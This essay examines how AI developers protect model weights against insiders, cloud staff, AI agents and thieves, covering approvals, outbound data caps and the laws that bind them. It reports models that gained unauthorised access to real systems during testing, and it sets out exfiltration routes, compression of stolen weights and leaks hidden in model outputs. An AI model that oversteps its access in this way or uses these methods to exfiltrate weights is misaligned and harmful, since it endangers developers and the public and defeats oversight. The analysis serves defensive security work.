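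RAND's 24-hour wait applies to changes in the code people use to access the weights, not to every request for access. It is meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. A similar wait on ordinary requests would delay the engineer with the garbled model at each request, while a wait on code changes affects far fewer people.

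Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is easily confused with SL3, RAND's third level. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including those with access to the weights. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 stops insiders with access, so a company that meets ASL-3 does not necessarily meet SL3.

### What the companies said in 2026

Under Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's specific tools may change, but its protections will be "at least as rigorous" as those in place in February 2026. Anthropic is also working towards stronger protections. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had given less attention to matching physical security. By January 2027 it aims to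 keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Less information is available about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says both have adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, but cautions that contributors do not necessarily endorse the document. An outsider cannot learn from either fact how an engineer at these companies requests the weights, who approves the request or when the access ends.

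According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to securing weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Anyone judging a company should therefore ask about its access procedure: how many people can request access, how long a permission lasts, and how many requests approvers refused last year.

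### The insider who is allowed to ask

ASL-3 lists "internal employees" among the people it protects against, but a footnote excludes some of them. Anthropic promised robust controls against what it calls basic insiders, who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. Sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access, are out of scope, as are insiders working for a foreign state.

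The labels "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading because they describe an insider's access to the weights, not their skill. An expert hacker on the staff with no route to the weights is a basic insider, while a junior engineer who can file a request is a sophisticated one. The standard therefore does not claim to stop anyone entitled to use two-party control. The procedure still hinders these people, since they need a second person and leave a record, but Anthropic did not claim that this was enough. When it announced the standard, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

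The company excluded targeted state attacks and about ten exceptionally capable private groups because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning does not apply to insiders, because an engineer who takes the weights could sell or publish them, which might then help the amateurs the standard was written to guard against.

A better defence of the exclusion is that such insiders are very hard to stop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a single compromised insider could take years of research within minutes. If so, a permission that expires after four hours does not help much. RAND's third level adds background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems, and training for staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites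 a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

The procedure works much better against careless employees, malicious employees whose role does not let them request access, and outsiders with a stolen password than against a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit someone who already has access. RAND points out that the recruiter can pose as someone working for a cause the employee supports, such as greater openness, so even a loyal employee may help the service unknowingly.

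### Two people who agree

Two-party control relies on the second person to refuse a dishonest request. If both people want to take the weights, the approval step won't stop them. The risk of such collusion depends partly on who chooses the approver.

The system should pick the approver at random, rather than let the engineer requesting access choose one. Suppose one employee in 200 would knowingly approve a theft. The chance of picking a willing approver at random is then 0.5%. If the engineer can choose among 50 colleagues, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%, although the engineer would still have to find that colleague without alerting the others.

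Reducing the number of authorised people reduces the number of pairs who could conspire by a larger factor. A hundred people form 4,950 possible pairs, while 20 people form only 190, about 26 times fewer. However, the members of a small group know each other well and may find it awkward to refuse each other.

The US government's standard catalogue of security controls suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues' draft, which builds on that catalogue, also requires at least one approver for operations on weights to be a custodian, someone from the most thoroughly vetted class of staff. The draft lets a company enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can act alone. Two dishonest people could still combine their parts, so at its fourth level RAND requires even a pair of people to get further approval before they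 can physically reach the protected machines.

### Emergencies and administrators

At some point a model will fail at night and the approver will not answer. A company that has not planned for this will probably improvise an exception. Anthropic's 2025 plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so the company had some exceptions when it published the standard. Exceptions are normal in a new security system, but a single one left open is enough for an attacker.

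The same government catalogue tells organisations to consider the risks of two-person approval when they must act immediately to protect the public or the environment. An outage at an AI company rarely poses that kind of danger. It costs money and annoys customers, but the company can usually restart the model from an existing copy without anyone having to read the weights. An emergency permission should therefore let staff restart the service but not copy the weights. RAND's second level already calls for a qualified security team on call at all hours, so a second approver can be on call too. At the fifth level, RAND puts security well ahead of keeping the service running, and if staff lose a key, the data it protects is permanently lost.

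Administrators pose a different problem because they can change the procedure itself. They maintain the list of approvers, set the expiry time and look after the logs. If one person can do all three, that person can get around the two-party control that applies to ordinary engineers. To prevent this, a second person must approve changes to the procedure's settings, and a separate team must run the system that holds the logs.

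At RAND's fourth level, the logs go through a one-way hardware link to a separate network, so that nobody can edit them afterwards. The level also adds monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive programming inside the enclosures that hold the weights and allow only tested code with an approved signature to run there. This rule would stop many honest improvisations as well as dishonest ones, and the engineer with the garbled model would have to plan each test in advance.

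### Staff at cloud companies

Much of this assumes that the developer owns the computers. When a developer rents servers, the cloud provider's employees maintain the machines and may be able to access them without going through the developer's approval system. Anthropic requires such providers to adopt equivalent controls, including approval by several people for code changes, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. But the provider operates those controls, so the developer largely has to rely on audits to know whether they work.

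*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that it would be a stretch to count everyone with persistent access at a partner organisation, such as employees of Amazon or Google, as insiders. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so it requires protection against these employees if they are outsiders but may not cover many of them if they are insiders. A company should state explicitly whether its partners' staff count as insiders.

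The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to its API and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They could do this for several weeks, and Anthropic confirmed the problem after an outside tip. The workers did not copy the weights, so this was less serious than theft, but it suggests that a developer can be slow to notice what its suppliers' staff are doing.

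Hardware may eventually reduce the need to trust these people. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, where the machine's owner cannot read it. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important but considered it immature. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips, whose makers do not claim that the chips resist physical attacks. Alternatively, a developer can run its own data centres, which leaves it with fewer outside staff to worry about but more guards and technicians of its own. Anthropic is starting to do this, and in October 2026 it added goals for physical security at its data centres.

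### When the requester is software

Software agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, do a growing share of the work at AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company was using Claude Opus 4.6 widely for research, model training and security in February 2026, sometimes without a human operator. An agent doing such work may need something that only a process with access to the weights can provide, so companies will eventually have to decide whether agents may request it.

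Tedious procedures do little to deter AI agents. An agent can write a detailed justification in seconds and does not give up because a form is long. Prison is no threat to it, and seeing its name in a log is unlikely to embarrass it. Agents can also file more requests than a person can reasonably review. If an agent files 200 requests a day and the approver spends two minutes on each, reviewing them takes nearly seven hours. If the company then hands the approvals to another copy of the same model, the two copies may share blind spots, and the second approval adds much less than a second person's would.

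Technical limits apply equally to people and programs because they do not rely on boredom or fear. A data cap lets through the same amount whoever or whatever is sending, and a rule that only signed code may run near the weights covers both. Expiry rules need adjusting, because an agent can renew a short permission indefinitely without tiring. The company should limit the total hours of access per week and the number of requests per day, as well as the length of each permission.

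Ceilings also have to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models, while being tested without their cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. The incidents did not involve requests for weights, but they show what an agent may do when a technical barrier that people rely on is missing.

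Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against foreign states to cover much of this threat, and their first draft contains no measures specific to such models. Until better measures exist, a cautious procedure gives each AI agent its own identity, bars it from requesting direct access to weights, and requires a named employee to submit any request the agent's work needs. That employee should use their own security key and understand the request well enough to explain it to the approver.

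## Limiting how fast data can leave: the arithmetic

Unlike an approval step, a cap on outbound data doesn't depend on anyone judging a request correctly. It works because the weights are far larger than most other data that leaves the systems storing them. An intruder who gets past every login and approval still has to send about a terabyte through the capped connection, which gives the company time to notice the transfer and cut it off.

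### Size, rate and detection time

Write *S* for the size of the file the thief needs, *R* for the highest total rate at which data can leave, and *D* for the time the company takes to detect the transfer and stop it. The cap works if

*S* / *R* > *D*.

*D* is the time from the first stolen byte until someone cuts the connection. It includes any hours an analyst spends deciding whether the alarm is real and finding a manager with the authority to interrupt a service customers pay for.

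A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, copying it out takes 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours and 20 minutes, so a thief could finish in one evening after the staff go home. The table shows how long the theft would take at lower caps, with and without first compressing the file to a quarter of its size.

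| Permitted rate | Full file | Compressed by a factor of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 35 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 3 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 122 days | 30 days |

By the same condition, a company must cap *R* below *S* / *D*. If it needs seven days to detect and stop a transfer, the cap must be below 1.7 megabytes a second for the full file and 430 kilobytes a second for the compressed one. If it needs 30 days, the limits fall to about 400 and 100 kilobytes a second. Halving the detection time doubles the allowable cap, so better monitoring leaves more capacity for customers. A company can find out its real detection time only by testing.

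Detection time is rarely predictable enough to express as a single number. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, instead assume a fixed chance *p* of catching the thief each day. The chance that a transfer lasting *T* days succeeds is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. Suppose *p* is 2% and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second. The thief succeeds 9% of the time with the full file and 54% of the time with a file compressed by a factor of four. A cap does little if the company hardly monitors its traffic. With the 0.1% daily chance of detection that Brown and colleagues use in their own estimates, even the 122-day transfer of the full file succeeds 89% of the time.

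The exception is a cap so low that the model is out of date before the thief has copied all of it. Thiergart and colleagues want this kind of limit for the highest security level, because it still works if all attempts at detection fail. At a cap of about 11 kilobytes a second, copying the full example file would take three years.

### How small the file can get

A thief does not need an exact copy. RAND notes that models perform decently with only four bits for each weight, which would halve the example file, and advises companies to assume that a thief will take this version. Shrinking the file by a factor of four would leave two bits for each weight. RAND also notes that in some common designs a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. The example file would then count as 105 gigabytes,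 and a company that needs 30 days to respond would have to cap outgoing data at about 40 kilobytes a second.

Brown and colleagues argue that thieves can compress weights much further than companies do, because a thief can accept a damaged copy and pay to retrain it. They estimate that thieves could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100, enough to cut a theft from months to days. These ratios assume a starting size of two bytes per weight. The example model uses one byte, so the factor of 16 becomes eight, and the 122 days become 15.

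The evidence is better for the lower end of that range. A model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to just over one bit per weight and then retrained, scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge exam, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it received much less retraining. The suggestion that a 70-billion-weight model could be made 160 times smaller is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody tested whether that model still gave good answers. RAND's tenfold margin covers the better-supported results, but a company protecting a very dangerous model may want a larger one.

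Companies cannot do much to make the file harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, its compressed size rose by only 3–10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records which server held the copy and when. It survived further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could help investigators work out where a stolen model came from, but it cannot stop a copy from leaving.

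### The floor set by customers

A server that only researchers use can work with a very low cap on outbound traffic, but a public server's cap must be high enough to let its answers out.

Brown and colleagues estimate that someone who generates ten pages of text a day receives about 30 kilobytes. An image adds 1.5 megabytes, half an hour of speech about 29 megabytes, and half an hour of video more than a gigabyte. With 100 million daily users, text alone comes to 3 terabytes a day, nearly enough for three copies of the example model. If each user also generates one image a day, the total rises to about 150 terabytes.

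Dividing the traffic among groups of servers, each with its own cap, slows a thief who controls only one group. If a thousand groups share the text equally, each sends 3 gigabytes a day and would need 350 days to leak the model. But the thief may control more than one group. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers and finishes before anyone can respond. The company therefore also has to watch the total across all its servers.

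A company can set a lower cap on outgoing data if it compresses its legitimate answers before they leave. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chat responses to about 9% of their original size, using a language model trained further on the relevant topic. Compression like this would let the company lower the cap in proportion. A thief could compress the weights too, but would gain less because weights are generally harder to compress than text.

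A more radical design puts the strongest model behind the tightest limit on outgoing data and lets it send out only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model outside that limit asks the questions and writes the reply. Ten answers take up only ten bits, so stealing the weights through that channel would be too slow to be practical, but customers would lose much of the strong model's ability. In a test on school maths problems that the weak model had failed and the strong one could solve, the weak model corrected 23% after ten answers from the strong model, compared with 19% when it answered its own questions. The strong model could also refer to the correct solutions during the test, which it could not do in real use.

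Less drastic changes are possible. Brown and colleagues suggest generating speech and images on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining experimental results before they cross the boundary.

A company can also check whether the answers contain hidden data. In the 2025 paper on verification, a trusted second server repeats a sample of the work and compares the original answers with what the model should have produced. On an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic to use, slowing the theft more than 200-fold. A thief who could have copied out a one-terabyte model in a day would need over 200 days.

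That result may be hard to turn into a practical alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that an alarm based on the 2025 method went off on nearly every stream of honest traffic. Their own method, which combines weak evidence from many responses, gave no false alarms in their trials. It caught the less informed of two simulated attackers after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model, but missed some slower leaks by the better-informed attacker over 250 responses. They conclude that such leaks might be too slow to steal a whole model but could still extract small secrets.

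### Every route out

*R* is the combined rate of every connection a thief could use. If a company limits customer traffic to 100 kilobytes a second but leaves a 1-gigabit-per-second link open for backups, a thief can copy the file out in 2.3 hours instead of 122 days. Log collection, software updates, research servers and links to cloud partners all need limits too. A thief who controls ten routes, each limited to 100 kilobytes a second, can finish in 12 days.

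The same problem arises with limits for individual people. At its third security level, RAND would let researchers run their own code on the weights if total output stayed below, say, 1% of the file's size a year, which is 10.5 gigabytes for the example model. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 50 gigabytes would leave each month. That is nearly five times the annual limit and enough to reach the cautious 105-gigabyte estimate in about two months, so a company that uses individual quotas also needs a limit on their total.

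Anyone doing this arithmetic should also check the units, since a byte is eight bits and published examples sometimes confuse the two. RAND equates 400 kilobytes an hour with about 100 bits a second, but the correct figure is about 890. The 2025 verification paper gives daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but its one-day estimate is correct only if the figure is in gigabytes.

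Some large transfers are legitimate. A new data centre needs a complete copy of the model, and few companies will wait 122 days for it, so someone will request an exception to the cap. Thiergart and colleagues would send such copies on encrypted physical media instead of opening a faster connection. They would also enforce the cap in hardware, which is safer because an intruder with an administrator's account could raise a limit set in software.

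When Anthropic introduced caps in May 2025, it called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. It expected the limits eventually to be so low that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise compromised much of its systems. The work had already forced the company to learn how data left its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying report gave the rate or the detection time, so an outsider cannot do the calculation for Anthropic. Its staff have since co-written all three papers on verification and compressing answers. This suggests that the company still takes the idea seriously, but it is little evidence of how low its own caps are.

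The experts RAND consulted in 2024 argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Much depends on how much data the system needs to send. A research cluster that sends out a few charts a day can have a cap so low that a thief would need decades to copy the weights out, but a service that streams video to millions of people could not operate under such a cap.

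### Small secrets and portable drives

A rate limit protects only large files. At 100 kilobytes a second, 5 megabytes of training code can be copied out in 50 seconds. Even at RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour, it takes only about half a day. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, which a network limit can't prevent.

The 256-bit encryption keys that RAND recommends for stored weights are even smaller, at 32 bytes each. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup from a less secure place needs only the key to decrypt the whole model, and the cap on how fast data can leave the main servers would not noticeably delay the key's theft.

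Limiting the rate protects small models less. A model with 30 billion weights at four bits each is 15 gigabytes, which would take about 42 hours to copy out at 100 kilobytes a second. RAND warns that limiting the rate may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

A portable drive bypasses the cap, and one that writes 500 megabytes a second can copy the example model in 35 minutes. The company has to prevent this with guards, searches and disabled ports.

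### Isolated networks and one-way links

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the outside, so *R* over the network is zero. At its third level, RAND offers this as an alternative to output limits. Engineers may run any code and read as much of the weights as they like, but they must work on isolated machines and cannot bring storage devices in or out. They can take out only what they remember or write on paper. RAND expects this to suit the most flexible research, though it costs more than the other options and is harder to extend to many people.

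Researchers also lose much of their normal way of working. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the protected areas contain no wireless devices, cameras or video-conferencing equipment. Outside data has to stay in a separate area until software and a human reviewer have checked it for hidden attacks. A researcher who wants to try a new public dataset may therefore have to wait, even if it is harmless.

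The draft adds a second barrier inside the isolated network by keeping the weights in enclosures with their own outbound caps. Each enclosure is in a single building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclosure. The draft says this rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large updates. Its one suggestion, which it labels speculative, is to carry the updates between buildings once a day on physical media. In 2025, Anthropic described its caps as a step towards the kind of isolation it is now prototyping.

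A data diode, a one-way hardware link that RAND's fourth level uses for logs, isolates machines less completely. If it points inwards, staff can send software and questions to the protected machines, and nothing can come back. But a data centre that answers questions also needs an outgoing link for the answers, and the usual calculation of how fast data can leave applies to that link.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that use diodes, strict separation between parts of the system and mathematically verified components to protect models that are already trained. RAND now argues that companies could use proven technology to build this specialised kind of facility to RAND's fifth security level, which it considered out of reach in 2024. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very little physical access, so RAND recommends them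 for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that also sells the same model to the public would still need copies on ordinary connected servers, and a thief could target those copies.

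## Making the procedure binding: who can waive it

An engineer who skips the second approval may lose their job, but if the chief executive drops the approval because it is holding up a launch, nobody has broken a rule. The company has to keep its internal procedure only if a law or a contract requires it.

A contract protects the procedure less than a law would, because the other party can waive it. A bank that runs a model on its own premises might agree with the developer that two people must approve any access to the weights. If both later find the rule a nuisance, they can delete the clause, and the public has no say in that decision even though it would bear much of the harm from a leak.

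### Who could relax Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contained detailed commitments but left the company wide discretion. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards met the required standard. They could approve temporary substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, and they resolved any ambiguity in the wording. They also proposed changes to the policy. The board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, but the policy gave the Trust no veto.

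Staff could report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covered procedure, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the board had followed the procedure when it approved a weaker rule without assessing whether that rule would prevent theft of the weights.

Anthropic's policy was never an unconditional promise. A footnote allowed the company to lower its own standards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

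Companies can also loosen voluntary rules over small problems. Anthropic (2026) reports that, after its first year under the policy, it found it had finished a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. The argument is plausible, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. But a company bound by law would have had to ask someone else for the longer interval.

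### Insiders and cloud staff

Before 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all insiders who could request access to the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. The change took effect shortly before the company first applied the standard to a model, so Anthropic never had to meet the earlier, broader standard.

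Anthropic gave two reasons in the change log. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and it argued that the few employees able to steal the model did not add much risk. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves. The first argument relies on the number of potential thieves being small, but the harm depends on how many people end up with the file.

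The policy still listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it was meant to stop. The critic who accused Anthropic in a forum post of missing its commitments pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres that serve Claude. If an executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have physical access to the machines. The critic thought this unlikely, but argued that Anthropic had promised protection against certain kinds of attacker, however weak their motive.

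Anthropic's staff gave replies that are hard to reconcile. Its deputy chief information security officer wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. A colleague said the May revision had put the critic's scenario out of scope. The colleague later explained that he took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, the standard covers a partner's technician who has physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He believed Anthropic was well protected against such technicians, and said he would push for clearer wording.

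These replies may all have been honest, but the dispute had no independent judge. Under the policy, Anthropic's executives decided what an ambiguous promise meant, even when someone accused the company of breaking it.

### What version 3 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the industry should do. The table compares the security measures in the two versions.

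| What the model can do | Required in May 2025 | Company plan in February 2026 | Recommended to the industry in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make much worse weapons | ASL-4 security expected, with details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Probably about RAND's SL4 |
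| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, to stop theft by states | Ambitious security research and central logs of critical work | Probably about RAND's SL4 |

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses to build defences while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument for a law that binds every developer, but it is less convincing for security than for some other safeguards. Strong security at Anthropic would keep its weights away from a foreign state even if its rivals did nothing, and this would be especially valuable if Anthropic had the strongest model.

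The new policy partly allows for that case. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic makes that judgment itself and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

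Anthropic's more ambitious security goals are now in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will try to avoid weakening a goal just because it cannot meet it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, notes that missing the goals would reflect poorly on the company. That would matter to a developer known for its concern with safety, but only if outsiders notice and care.

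In its February policy, Anthropic also says that developers of models that could dramatically speed up research will probably need controls to stop all employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from evading the company's rules on using the model. This is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. Even if a company splits a key between two people so that no executive can unlock the weights alone, its board could order both key holders to cooperate.

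Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. A revision in April strengthened outside control by letting the Trust request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* reduced scrutiny inside the company. Unredacted risk reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's reason was that a growing company should not share its most sensitive information so widely. This makes sense as a defence against insiders, but it also means that fewer employees can notice a broken promise.

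### California: write a procedure, then follow it

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have procedures but does not forbid them to transfer weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the Diffusion Rule. Its main duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. They must write, publish, implement and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

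The law requires the framework to describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company therefore has to address the insiders whom Anthropic left out of ASL-3, but it can still authorise any transfer it likes, because the wording covers only unauthorised ones. The duty also ends for a model's weights once the company releases them.

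SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so one company's framework could describe two-party control, a data cap and regular staff screening, while another's described little more than passwords. The law has force because companies must comply with their own frameworks. A company whose framework includes two-party control breaks the law if it abandons that control without changing the framework.

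The company can still change the framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop its second approver on 1 March and not tell the public until 31 March. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a stricter deadline, since the company promises to publish any new version on or before the day it takes effect.

SB 53 does not create a body of inspectors to check how a company guards its weights. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The law protects certain employees who report problems, and they may be the most likely to notice that approvals have stopped. A company can redact its published framework to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, but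 it must explain the redactions and keep the full information for five years. An investigator who later obtains the full version may be able to see exactly what the company had committed to do.

The bill sets a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow one's own framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). An earlier version allowed up to $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

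The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, may be less than the cost of following the procedure. Suppose approvals take each of 200 researchers two hours a week, 50 weeks a year, and their time is worth $300 an hour. Dropping the approvals would save 200 × 2 × 50 × $300 = $6 million a year. If a court counted every unapproved access as a separate violation, the fines could soon exceed the saving. A company is easy to find and sue, so *r* in the deterrence formula is close to 1. But *p*, the chance of detection, may be low unless an employee reports the lapse or an incident exposes it.

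The law's largest gap is in its rules for reporting stolen weights. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers that a spy has copied its best model therefore has no duty under this definition to report the theft unless someone has been hurt as a result.

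According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed the definition this way during the bill's passage. A narrow definition spares companies from reporting every misconfigured permission. But authorities have the best chance of limiting the damage before anyone uses the stolen copy. Anthropic (2026) proposed a better definition in its June framework for national legislation, which would include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not it had caused harm.

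### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice or in some other way. The code gives more detail than the act about what a company should protect, and its chapter on safety and security expressly covers unreleased model parameters and threats from insiders.

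The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Even a 2% chance of receiving that fine amounts to an expected fine of €12 million, more than the saving in the 200-researcher example. The maximum is unlikely for a first lapse, but the EU can impose a fine large enough to matter to a company of this size.

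New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require procedures but leave the transfer itself legal. The New York act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A repeat offender therefore risks more there than in California, but far less than in Europe.

GovAI observes that the rules in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. This helped legislators write duties that companies could meet. But it also meant that they started from terms the companies had chosen, and the companies know far more than the regulators about what those terms mean in practice.

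### Which standard the law could point to

A law can leave the details to a technical standard. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using national and international standards and industry best practice, but does not specify which ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned RAND's report, the US government's catalogue of security controls and several general certifications. Anthropic promised to align with them "where appropriate", so it still decided which parts to adopt.

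RAND's third security level would probably be the easiest of the existing texts to turn into a legal duty, because an inspector can count the accounts that can copy the weights. But a legislature that adopted RAND's maximums would settle by law a question that RAND's experts disagreed on.

The 2026 draft for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues looks more like a formal standard, but it is too strict to be a general legal duty. A law that required the draft in full would either stop some ordinary work, such as training one model across several sites, or need so many exemptions that it would have little effect. The draft could suit a narrower duty, such as one covering a model that the government considers critical to national security.

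Lawmakers could also draw on SP 800-239, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in July 2026. Private companies normally don't have to follow NIST's publications unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Writing the draft into law would be risky because NIST may still change it.

Lawmakers who refer to a standard must choose between a fixed edition and whichever edition is current. A fixed edition becomes outdated as attackers improve. If the law automatically adopts new editions, the organisation that revises the standard can change companies' legal duties, and the experts it consults may work for those companies.

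In its 2026 policy, Anthropic prefers arguments to lists of controls. It wants each developer to make a strong case that theft of its weights will not significantly increase the chance of a catastrophe, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether the case is adequate. A list is easier to check than an argument, but a company can complete it and still be insecure. A developer can address new kinds of attack in an argument, but the argument will constrain the developer only if the judge has the technical knowledge to assess it and the power to reject it.

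A law could require a few controls that don't depend on a particular product, such as two approvers for any copy of the full weights, permissions that expire, and logs that the requester cannot edit. It could also require the developer to argue that its other measures are enough for the model in question.

### A federal role in laboratory security

Some proposals from November 2026 would go beyond rules for companies and give the federal government a role in securing the laboratories. The best argument for this is that a private company is badly placed to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. The company can check an applicant's references, but it cannot search classified records or learn from the government's spies that someone has targeted one of its engineers.

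One argument against having officials help run the security system is that they may become another group of insiders, with their own accounts and perhaps their own copies of the weights. The government is also a potential customer and may want to use a model quickly, so it is not neutral. A company could no longer waive the procedure alone, but officials could, possibly in secret.

A government might also use its security powers for other purposes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how abruptly officials can restrict a company on national security grounds. Stationing federal officials permanently in the laboratory could make such interventions more precise, because the officials would know what the company can and cannot do, but it could equally make them more frequent.

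A more limited role for the government would avoid some of these problems. It could vet staff, warn companies about threats and test their defences without holding the weights or controlling who uses the model. This would give companies help they can't easily get elsewhere. Officials would still learn sensitive details of the companies' defences, which would help a thief if the government leaked them.

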